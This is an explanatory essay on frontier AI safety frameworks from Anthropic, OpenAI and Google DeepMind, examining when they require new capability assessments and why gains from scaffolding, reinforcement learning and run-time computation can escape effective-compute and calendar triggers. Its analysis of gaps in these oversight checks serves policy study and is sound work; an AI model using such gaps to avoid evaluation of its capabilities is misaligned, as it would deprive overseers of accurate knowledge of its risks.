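# When frontier AI safety frameworks require a new capability assessment, and whether scaffolding gains count

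## What prompts a new capability assessment, and the terms involved

A frontier safety framework is a published policy that describes how an AI developer tests its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it does with the results. Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or filters on what users can get from it. METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, surveyed twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer carries out a capability assessment, in which it runs a set of tests and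 then judges what the results mean.

A capability assessment covers the model and the software available at the time of testing. The developer then keeps the model in service, often for months. During that time, customers connect it to new tools, researchers find better ways of prompting it, and the developer may fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on selected examples. Any of these changes can make the existing model more capable. In announcing its first framework, Anthropic (2023) compared the policy with the safety testing that carmakers and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. The comparison fits the first assessment better than the period after it, because other people's discoveries do not usually make a car more powerful once it has been sold.

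A framework needs a rule for deciding when an assessment is out of date. A trigger is the condition in that rule. When it occurs, the developer must carry out a new capability assessment or a new risk analysis.

### One model, two measurements

Suppose a model is asked to fix a bug in a computer program. In the first test, someone pastes in the code, and the model gets one reply. It cannot run anything or find out whether its fix works.

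In the second test, the same model, with unchanged weights, works in a loop. Ordinary software gives it the task, runs each command it writes in a terminal, returns the output, and prompts it for the next command. When a correction fails, the model can read the error message and try another. The model also keeps a file of notes, so its early findings are still available after the start of the session has dropped out of the text it can process at once. The software around the model is called a scaffold or harness.

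To illustrate why the loop matters, suppose the job takes twenty steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. If it can't go back, it completes the whole job in about 36% of attempts (0.95^20). Now suppose it notices every failed step and tries that step once more. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so the model completes about 95% of jobs (0.9975^20). This calculation assumes that the model spots each mistake and does not repeat it, so a real gain could be much smaller. The model's weights and its accuracy on each try are the same in both cases.

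The wording of a developer's threshold determines which of the two measurements is relevant to safety. OpenAI's first framework, the beta version of its Preparedness Framework (2023), defined several thresholds by what a model could do with tools or scaffolding. One way to reach the "high" level in cybersecurity was for a "tool-augmented model" to find and develop proofs-of-concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention. One way to reach "medium" in autonomy was for a model to do well-specified coding tasks "with basic scaffolding". A developer that tested only the single reply would not be measuring the capabilities that thresholds like these describe.

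Two more terms describe the work between the bare model and the equipped one. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do in a test. METR lists fine-tuning the model not to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning it on the relevant tasks, improving prompts, adding tools, and allowing more computation while the model works on its answer. A post-training enhancement is any improvement made after the main training run, using much the same techniques. The terms differ in purpose and timing. For example, a scaffold that testers build for an assessment counts as elicitation, but the same scaffold counts as an enhancement if a product team ships it six months later.

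An assessment can underestimate a model's capabilities for two reasons. The testers may have neglected techniques that already existed, which is called under-elicitation and which more careful testing would fix. Or they may have done everything possible at the time, and someone later developed better techniques that even more careful testing could not have included.

### Where the frameworks come from

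METR, then called ARC Evals, originated the idea. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says a developer should specify what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to deploy or scale up further until those protections improve. A footnote defines "scaling" broadly to include better plugins and tools, prompting, elicitation and fine-tuning. METR's definition therefore included gains from tools from the beginning, and a developer that tracked only the size of its training runs would miss part of what METR meant by scaling.

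METR published that text on 26 September 2023. Anthropic had put the first such policy into effect a week earlier, with advice from METR. Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at level 2, for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves without human help.

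A model met the definition of level 3 if it could do one of these things immediately, or after further post-training work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. Anthropic defined that work as the best elicitation techniques it knew of at the time, and named fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering. Read literally, the definition meant that an unchanged model could move up to level 3 because the best known techniques had become stronger or cheaper. It also made refusals largely irrelevant to a model's level, since someone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove the refusals by fine-tuning within the same 1%.

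OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its beta framework, which committed it to testing what it called the "worst known case": versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safety measures in place, alongside base models with prompts tailored to the task. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks, and four more have since joined them.

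METR counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. Nine addressed the timing or frequency of evaluations, and seven stated an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. The frameworks from Magic, an American coding start-up, and Naver, a Korean internet company, addressed timing or frequency but not full elicitation. A developer with such a framework may test on schedule and still underestimate its model's capabilities each time.

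GovAI, an AI governance research centre, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the frameworks served as a foundation for statutes in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. The frameworks keep changing, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, is the ninth version in under three years. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that cover all its publicly available models. Between reports, it must produce a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

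### Why a reassuring result goes stale

Success in a test is fairly conclusive evidence that a model can do a task, but failure shows only that these testers, with this scaffold, did not get the model to do it. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, in a passage that METR reproduces, OpenAI wrote that scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, and that it therefore regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A developer that releases a model without the stronger safeguards relies most on the model's failures in tests, and later improvements in scaffolding or elicitation can overturn those results.

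Developers need triggers for testing because serious evaluations are too slow to run every day, and Anthropic expected them to need their own fine-tuning. METR also worried about evaluations that would constantly raise false alarms. In its beta framework, OpenAI promised to evaluate "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". That aim is right but circular on its own, because a developer has to measure a capability to learn that it has changed.

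Developers get out of the circle by watching for something cheaper to observe than the capability itself. They have used three such signs:

- a multiple of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms
- the passage of a set period of time
- a judgement that the model or the product has changed enough to matter

Anthropic's first policy combined two triggers. The company would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". By using both, Anthropic acknowledged that a compute rule could miss better tools, which may involve no training.

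Companies can also save effort by testing in two stages. METR quotes frameworks from Microsoft and from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, under which the company runs a preliminary assessment first and a full one only if the early results warrant it. If the testers use an old scaffold in the preliminary assessment, they will miss any gain that depends on a new one, and that gain will not trigger the full assessment.

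### Four outcomes for a gain made after testing

Suppose a developer assesses a model on a dangerous task in January, finds it below the threshold and releases it. By June, someone has built a scaffold that makes the same model much better at that task. There are four possibilities.

1. The gain sets off a new test. A trigger fires, and the developer assesses the model again with the better scaffold.
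2. The scaffold used in the test anticipated the gain. The January testers already had equipment as good as June's, so their result still holds.
3. The gain falls within the safety margin. The January scaffold was weaker, but the developer had set its alarm some way below the dangerous level, and the improved system is still short of danger.
4. Nobody counts the gain. The January scaffold was weaker, no margin is wide enough to cover the difference, and no trigger fires. The old result stays on file although it is no longer true.

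A new test is the most dependable outcome because it is the only one that measures the improved system after the improvement exists. This is true only if the testers use the new scaffold rather than repeat the January procedure on a later date.

The frameworks' wording differs on how far ahead testers should look. In the passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI intends to test with "the best presently-available scaffolds", and Meta seeks to account for tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem". Under either wording, a developer can test very well and still not account for a scaffold released later. Google DeepMind aims to assess the capabilities of "systems that will likely be produced with the model". That would include a scaffold nobody has built yet, if the testers can guess what it will look like and build an equivalent.

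Setting a safety margin, or buffer, requires an estimate of how much future scaffolds will add to a model's capabilities, but not a guess about their design. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, mainly because a model in training can overshoot a threshold between tests. The company also relied on the buffer in case testers had under-elicited a model already in use, and it said that higher safety levels might need a more conservative buffer because of the pace of progress in post-training and elicitation techniques. Because the same buffer would cover both, any overshoot in training would leave less of it for gains after release. METR's guide to evaluating autonomous abilities offers a way to make what METR calls "rough predictions" of the effect of post-training enhancements.

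Gains also accumulate. A better prompt in February, a memory tool in April and a new scaffold in June might each fit within the margin but together exceed it. A gain that the margin covered at first can therefore go uncounted once later gains have used the margin up, until the next scheduled assessment measures it.

Capability gains that arise outside the developer are the most likely to go uncounted. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. If a customer writes a better scaffold around a model already on sale, it is not clear that this counts as a new or updated deployment. Amazon's promise to re-evaluate deployed models before major updates has the same gap.

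Under Anthropic's first policy, if it became apparent that testers had under-elicited a deployed model and that it could pass the tests for the next level, the company would stop deploying it to new customers and examine existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected the buffer to make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. The provision applied only after this discovery, which required someone to run the model with the better scaffold on the dangerous task.

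## Triggers based on effective compute

The compute used to train a model is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to adjust its weights. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, so compute is a useful early signal that a new model may need testing. But a raw count doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. Researchers keep finding ways to produce an equally good model with fewer operations, so two training runs that use the same compute a year apart can produce models of very different ability.

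Effective compute adjusts the number of training operations for improvements in the training recipe. Suppose a developer trains its next model with twice as many operations as the last one, using a recipe that is 2.5 times as efficient, meaning the old recipe would have needed 2.5 times as many operations to produce the same result. Effective compute has then risen fivefold (2 × 2.5), which is enough to require testing under a rule that applies after every fourfold rise, but not under one set at sixfold. If the developer had counted only operations, it would have recorded a doubling, which is too small to trigger either rule.

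### How Anthropic and Google defined it

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The company proposed to estimate effective compute by tracking how capabilities scale, for example using cross-entropy loss on a test set, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training.

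The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, described effective compute as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. The framework roughly equated a sixfold rise in effective compute with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure is what one would expect if a developer enlarges the model and its dataset by the same factor, because the compute needed is roughly proportional to their product, and 2.45 × 2.45 is about 6.

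By May 2025, Anthropic had defined effective compute more exactly in version 2.2 of its policy. A pretrained model has K times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would with K times the training compute. The company planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted combination of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It also called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric.

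Under the 2023 wording, "pretraining or fine-tuning techniques", a developer could argue that a better fine-tuning method had raised a model's effective compute. The 2025 wording, "a pretrained model", made that argument hard to support, and Anthropic put fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding under a separate six-month rule.

### Turning a loss into a multiple

To calculate the multiple, a developer trains a series of models with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute, and fits a curve to their losses. It then measures the new model's loss and uses the curve to find how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach that loss. Dividing this amount of compute by the baseline model's compute gives K.

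A common form for the curve is L = E + A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is a floor that reflects how unpredictable the text itself is. The constants A and α come from the fit. If the baseline model has loss L₀ and the new one has loss L₁, then

K = ((L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E))^(1/α)

A hypothetical example shows how sensitive this calculation is to error. Suppose the floor is 1.70, α is 0.15 and the baseline loss is 2.00. A fourfold rise in effective compute lowers the loss to about 1.944, and a sixfold rise lowers it to about 1.929. If the developer measures the loss as 0.01 too high or too low, an error of about 0.5%, it will calculate a multiple of 3.1 or 5.3 when the true value is 4. An error of that size is enough to change whether a test is triggered. An error in the estimated floor has a similar effect. Real curves will have other constants, but on any curve that flattens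 as compute grows, small errors in loss will produce large errors in K.

The choice of text can also determine whether a 4x rule applies. Suppose a new model matches a sixfold scale-up on code but only a twofold scale-up on science. If the developer averages the two multiples on a logarithmic scale with equal weights, the result is about 3.5, which is below the threshold. With three quarters of the weight on code, it is about 4.6, which is above it. Anthropic's plan to use risk-relevant data was an improvement on general text, since a model can get much better at code without getting much better at predicting encyclopaedia articles. The plan also gave whoever set the weights some influence over when testing happened.

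More seriously, loss can fall smoothly while dangerous abilities rise abruptly. In the twenty-step job described earlier, a model that cannot go back finishes about 12% of jobs at 90% accuracy per step and 36% at 95%. A modest improvement in prediction could therefore triple the success rate on a long task. A developer that tests at fixed multiples of effective compute assumes that no such jump will happen between tests, an assumption that becomes harder to defend as the multiple grows.

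### The multiples and what they compare

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set different thresholds, and their commitments differed in firmness. Anthropic said it "will conduct" an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including increases during a training run. Google said it was "aiming" to evaluate at every sixfold increase. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to test "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough".

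OpenAI's mention of breakthroughs seems to be a precaution, since effective compute is already supposed to include better algorithms. A developer can express a new method's gains as a multiple of effective compute only after measuring them, and some methods might improve abilities that the chosen measure does not cover. The breakthrough clause lets the company test without calculating that multiple first.

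A lower multiple requires more frequent testing. A hundredfold increase in effective compute would trigger six assessments at a 2x threshold, three at 4x and two at 6x. Anthropic chose 4x with a slightly larger safety margin so that training could continue during testing. It also suggested that higher safety levels might warrant testing at every 2x. But its default was still 4x in May 2025, when, by its own account, it activated the level 3 safeguards for some models.

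Small releases present a different problem. Suppose each new model has 1.5 times its predecessor's effective compute, and the developer does no full assessment between releases.

| Release | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the last fully assessed model | Rule that applies for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x | none |
| 2 | 1.5x | 2.3x | 2x |
| 3 | 1.5x | 3.4x | none |
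| 4 | 1.5x | 5.1x | 4x |
| 5 | 1.5x | 7.6x | 6x |

If the developer compares each release only with its predecessor, it records a 1.5x increase every time and never has to test under any of the three rules, even though the fifth model has more than seven times the effective compute of the last model it assessed. The baseline therefore matters as much as the multiple. In version 2.2, Anthropic specified that each model is compared with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. OpenAI refers to "a >2x effective compute increase" without specifying a baseline. Google's "every 6x" suggests a running total but isn't explicit.

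Anthropic could also act before a model reached the multiple. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment at any time. If a model came out just below a capability threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were in place. If Anthropic had a model that needed level 3 security the company could not yet provide, it would pause the training of any model with at least as much effective compute, that is, any model at least as capable.

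How often these triggers apply depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's current policy gives an illustrative example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At that pace, effective compute would double in 3.8 months, quadruple in 7.6 months and increase sixfold in 9.8 months. A company with a 4x rule and a six-month rule would usually reach the six-month date first, unless it released a model much larger than the last.

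### Why a better scaffold scores 1x

Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks with the scaffold its testers used, and 50% with a scaffold someone builds six months later. The weights are the same. Under any of the methods Anthropic and Google proposed, the model's effective compute has not changed, so the multiple is 1.

A new scaffold does not change test-set loss, because the model only predicts each next piece of a given text and has no terminal, notes or second attempt. It does not change a scaling-law estimate either, because the developer calculates that from the model's size, data, algorithms and training compute. Anthropic's weighted datasets were closer to the dangerous tasks, but the company planned to use them during pretraining, which in this example ended long before anybody wrote the scaffold.

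The result follows from the definition, so even a scaffold that took the model from 20% to 95% would score 1x. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied to existing models as well as new ones, and called for no further testing of any model that was not "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model with unchanged weights could never meet the 4x criterion, so only the six-month rule or the officer's discretion could lead to a new comprehensive assessment.

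Google's triggers were an even poorer match for the capabilities it wanted to assess. It said in a footnote that a model's capabilities include those resulting from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". A better scaffold could therefore bring a model closer to a dangerous level by Google's definition while its effective compute stayed at 1x. Google's other trigger, every three months of fine-tuning progress, did not mention scaffolding either.

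Anthropic explained that it measured post-training improvements in calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for their effect, and that it was looking for ways to include them in an overall measure. In principle, it could use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the amount of additional training compute that would have produced the same improvement as the scaffold. But measuring this gain would require running the scaffolded model on the relevant tasks, which is much of the testing that the trigger was supposed to call for.

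### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

Reinforcement learning, like scaffolding, could improve a model's capabilities without being counted by a pretraining metric. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Whether a measure of effective compute included reinforcement learning depended on what the developer measured and when, although it would seem to belong in any such measure because it changes the weights and uses training compute.

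Take an invented case. A developer starts from a pretrained model that it has already assessed and adds a reinforcement learning stage that costs a further 10% of the original training compute. The finished model solves coding problems as well as the old recipe would have done with five times the compute. The developer could then record any of three figures:

- 1.1x, if it counts operations
- 1x, if it relies on the measurement it made during pretraining
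- 5x, if it tests the finished model on coding problems and compares the result with the old scaling trend

Only the last figure would trigger a 4x rule. The main text of Anthropic's version 2.2 supported using that figure, since the 4x criterion was meant to identify a model "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains". The footnote defining effective compute suggested otherwise, because it referred to a pretrained model and described tracking effective compute during pretraining. Anthropic's 2023 definition counted better fine-tuning techniques, but its example measure, test-set loss, would have detected them poorly. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, which it can get better at without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

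OpenAI's breakthrough clause would arguably have applied to the arrival of reasoning models. It is less clear whether the clause would have applied to each later increase in reinforcement learning, because using more of a known method is not a breakthrough. The 2x rule would have covered those increases only if OpenAI counted them as effective compute, and the sentence containing the rule gives no method for counting it.

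Effective compute does not count extra computation at run time at all. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the user lets the model try ten times, and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Letting the model reason for longer before it answers can have a similar effect. Neither change involves training, so effective compute stays at 1x even when the user uses ten or a hundred times as much computation on each answer. A customer can make either change the day after the developer's assessment.

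Both routes became more important after the companies wrote their first frameworks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". Its example of a generational improvement was the step between two reasoning models, OpenAI o1 and OpenAI o3. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), by August 2026 OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for deployment and was keeping its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold. If such a run starts from a pretrained model that the developer has already measured, a metric tracked only during pretraining would score it at 1x, however much compute the run uses.

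### How the multiples disappeared

Google DeepMind was the first of the three to drop its numerical trigger. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) replaced "every 6x" with an intention to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities over earlier models. The company also said it might test more often, or lower its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggested that its safety margin was no longer adequate. The passage on testing gives no reason for the change. The new wording is better suited to reasoning models and scaffolds, because an exceptional increase in capabilities could come from any source. It is also much harder to violate, because "regularly" sets no maximum interval between evaluations.

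OpenAI followed in April 2025. Version 2 of its framework has no 2x rule and relies instead on the condition about new or updated deployments described earlier. OpenAI said it made the update partly because reasoning advances needed less training, so it could release better models more often. It concluded that it needed evaluations that could keep up with frequent releases, with occasional deeper investigations to check them. OpenAI did not connect this argument about testing to the 2x rule, but the argument undermines the rule because, if capabilities can rise without much training, a doubling of training compute is a poor guide to when they have risen.

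Critics of the new version were more concerned with how little it bound the company. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and contained almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, which readers had to look for in the system cards OpenAI publishes with its models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes because it was incomplete. That is a fair complaint about any framework that changes often, since outsiders have to compare the versions line by line to find out which promises a company has withdrawn.

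OpenAI still uses compute thresholds for another purpose. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI refers to the compute thresholds in legislation and explains that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. Those thresholds help determine which models a law covers. They are not multiples of effective compute, and a model already above a threshold does not cross it again when it improves. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the Preparedness Framework is due to change again.

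Anthropic kept its effective compute multiple the longest. In October 2024, it revised its policy to relax the calendar rule and drop its fixed safety margin, arguing that the science of evaluations could not support a precise figure, but it kept the 4× multiple. Anthropic dropped the multiple when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version now in force mentions "4× Effective Compute" only in its list of past changes, and relies instead on Anthropic's own judgement of whether a model is significantly more capable, or significantly riskier, than earlier ones.

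Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite did not mention effective compute, and its reasons concerned the policy as a whole. It said that preset capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than the company expected, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for more capable models. Its example of the ambiguity was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

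An exact trigger for a test is less useful if the test cannot settle the question. But a company with ambiguous results still has reason to test again whenever a model improves, and a fixed multiple of effective compute was one way to make sure it did. An appendix to Anthropic's current policy defends a related change, the move away from fixed lists of safeguards for future models, by calling such lists "overly rigid". Anthropic could say the same of the 4x trigger, but the appendix covers only safeguards.

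Removing the multiples weakens the trigger for large new training runs, because employees can no longer point to a number chosen in advance when a release is urgent and the model is at 4.3x. The number was mostly an internal constraint, since an outsider would have needed the company's own loss curves to check it. The removal matters much less for scaffolds and extra computation at run time, which the multiples never counted. A judgement about whether a model is "significantly more capable" can include those gains if somebody has measured them.

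Anthropic no longer uses effective compute to decide when to test, but it still uses the idea to explain one of its capability thresholds. That threshold concerns AI systems that dramatically accelerate AI research, and part of its definition is a doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic explains the doubling using the ninefold annual increase described above. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' worth of progress, or an effective scale-up of about 81x. A 4x rule would then trigger a new assessment roughly every four months.

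## Triggers based on elapsed time

A better scaffold doesn't change a model's effective compute, so a developer that tracks only effective compute can rely on an old test result indefinitely. A calendar rule requires the developer to test again after a set number of months, whether or not it has measured or even noticed an improvement. The new test can therefore catch gains from a scaffold that a customer built without the developer's knowledge. The disadvantage is that the developer sometimes tests when little has changed, while a sudden gain soon after one test isn't assessed until the next.

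### From three months to six

Anthropic set its three-month interval in 2023 in a sentence that begins "During model training and fine-tuning", so it is somewhat unclear whether the interval also covered models that the company had finished training and was already selling. On a narrow reading, it applied only while somebody was still changing a model's weights. One stated purpose was to keep up with better tools, which favours a wider reading because tools keep improving after training ends. Anthropic also wanted its testers to use elicitation techniques close to its best, so a quarterly test ought to have included the company's best scaffolds.

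Google DeepMind's three-month trigger measured fine-tuning progress rather than elapsed time. If its researchers did not fine-tune a model for three months while outside developers built much better agents around it, it would be unclear whether a test was due. Google DeepMind dropped this trigger in 2025, along with its effective compute multiple.

Anthropic doubled its interval in October 2024. Version 2.0 of its policy required a full assessment of a model once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Anthropic explained in a footnote that this broad category included "improved prompting and agent scaffolding", whereas the 2023 rule had mentioned only "tooling". The footnote was the clearest statement in any of Anthropic's triggers that scaffolding counted, but Anthropic had no metric for the improvement itself and counted only the months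 in which scaffolds might improve.

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and over developing better methods. It had also just finished a round of testing three days late, and it expected the extra time to prevent rushed, lower-quality elicitation.

This argument is reasonable, because one careful test can be more useful than two hurried ones. If a thorough round of testing lasts a month, it takes up a third of testers' time on a three-month cycle and a sixth on a six-month cycle. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks. A hurried team with an old scaffold measures 30% in March and again in June, and reports both times that the model is below the threshold. A team that spends the whole period building a good scaffold measures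 50% in June and finds that the model is above the threshold.

But Anthropic could have moved the full assessment to every six months and kept a short agentic test, using the newest scaffold, every three. The 2023 policy already allowed evaluations in stages of increasing difficulty, in which testers might begin with a simple multiple-choice test and go further only if the model did well. Multiple-choice questions would reveal little about an agent scaffold, but a short agentic test would reveal more.

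### The two-stage procedure

Under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic first conducted a preliminary assessment to check whether a model was "notably more capable", meaning that it had reached either the fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated enhancements. If so, Anthropic then conducted a comprehensive assessment.

For the six-month condition, the preliminary assessment only required checking how much time had passed, not testing new scaffolds on dangerous tasks. If a scaffold appeared in month two and raised a model's success rate from 20% to 50%, the model would still not qualify for a comprehensive assessment until month six. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order one sooner, but only after learning of the scaffold and suspecting that it mattered.

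In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". As Anthropic set it out, this required four things:

1. **Threat models.** The company had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and serious ways in which people could misuse the model, and that it was not leaving out any substantial risk.
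2. **Evaluations.** Testers had to produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a poor score did not come from a fault in the test.
3. **Elicitation.** Researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's had to try, and fail, to get sufficiently useful results. They tested the model without its safety training and considered what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.
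4. **Forecasting.** Staff had to estimate informally how much elicitation techniques would improve before the next round, and how the model would then perform on the same tasks.

The third requirement would normally cover a scaffold invented since the previous assessment. The fourth used forecasts to account for scaffolds that did not exist yet, though Anthropic admitted that it would have to improve these forecasts before anyone could rely on them to judge risk.

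The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the evidence was sufficient. If it was not, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards, even if nobody had demonstrated the dangerous ability. The six-month date was therefore important because the company had to make the case for safety again, whereas between assessments the previous finding stood unless somebody challenged it.

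Older models complicated the timing, because Anthropic's baseline for comparison was the last model it had fully assessed, which might be a different one. Suppose Anthropic assesses model A in January, then assesses and releases the stronger model B in May. By July, new scaffolds have been appearing for six months since A's assessment, but only two months have passed since the company's last comprehensive assessment. On one reading, the May assessment restarted the clock for both models.

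That would be sensible if B, tested with the best scaffolds available in May, was below every threshold, because A was weaker and almost certainly below them too. It would be a mistake if B crossed a threshold and went on sale with stronger safeguards, because B's result would then provide no reassurance about A, which would still be on sale with the weaker ones. This became possible in practice in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for some models. The policy covered "both new and existing models, as needed", which left the company to decide when an existing model needed reassessment.

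### The dispute over "routinely"

Anthropic promised to test models "routinely" but did not define the word. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, criticized this promise in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He thought a six-month interval was fine for the time being, but objected that the comprehensive assessment depended on a preliminary one with no deadline. He wanted Anthropic to promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

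An employee on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the new policy, replied that this objection was self-contradictory. The employee read the policy as already containing the promise Stein-Perlman was asking for.

Stein-Perlman replied with an example. If "routinely" means at least once every two months, Anthropic might carry out a preliminary assessment after five and a half months, find that six months had not yet passed, and not check again until seven and a half months. The comprehensive assessment would then start six weeks late without violating the wording. He agreed that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, but he wanted a commitment he could cite when comparing companies, and a policy that would still be good enough if another company adopted it.

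Another participant pointed out that the two sides might be measuring the interval to different events. The 2023 policy apparently required each round of testing to finish within three months of the end of the previous one, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a thorough round will take. If the new interval ran to the start of testing, Anthropic could not quite promise a completed assessment every six months. The participant thought the deadline for the preliminary assessment had been left out by accident.

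Stein-Perlman was right about the policy's wording, but the employee was probably right about its intention. Another sentence in the policy gives the employee some support, because it committed Anthropic to aim to finish testing within about a month of a model *reaching* the "notably more capable" standard. A model meets the six-month condition after six months whether or not anyone checks, so testing should have ended by about month seven. In Stein-Perlman's example, testing would not start until after that. But the target applied only "ideally", so it was not a firm deadline.

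The company could have settled the matter by adding one sentence. It revised the policy twice the following spring but kept the word "routinely" in the May 2025 version, which remained in force until February 2026.

### How much can change between tests

A late test matters more when capabilities grow faster. One common measure of capability is the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) in m months.

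| Time since the last assessment | How the delay arises | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Anthropic's 2023 interval | 1.7x |
| 6 months | Anthropic's 2024 interval | 2.8x |
| 7 months | six months, plus a month to finish testing | 3.4x |
| 8.5 months | Stein-Perlman's late check, plus a month to finish testing | 4.4x |

A fixed interval becomes less protective as progress speeds up. If the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows 1.7x in six months. If it doubles every four months, the best models would go from one-hour tasks to tasks of almost three hours in the same period. A company would then have to test every three months to keep the growth between tests to 1.7x. Stein-Perlman accepted six months only "for now". He thought that once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, developers should not rely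 on a test from the past six months and a safety margin. He would have preferred tests of the final model before release, though he recognised that these would delay releases and tempt companies to hurry the testing.

The table cannot show how much an unchanged model gains from better scaffolds. The trend in task length comes largely from new models, and a model that the developer tested six months ago could have gained much less.

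In a footnote about the overall pace of AI progress, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements had the same effect as tripling training compute each year, or about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. At that rate, gains would take about 15 months to reach 4x, the multiple Anthropic used for its other trigger. If the estimate is right, the six-month rule brought scaffolding gains to testers' attention much sooner than a 4x rule would have, even one whose metric could count them.

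However, the estimate is a weak basis for setting an interval. Stein-Perlman suspected that 3x a year was too high, and a lower rate would make six months look even more cautious. A yearly average also hides the gains that matter most to a tester, because new scaffolds arrive irregularly and one that adds little on most tasks may add a great deal on hacking or laboratory planning.

### Risk Reports since 2026

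Anthropic ended the six-month rule with version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, a range bounded by its original three-month testing interval and the six-month interval that followed. But the deadline now applies to the report rather than the tests, so a new report can describe old tests.

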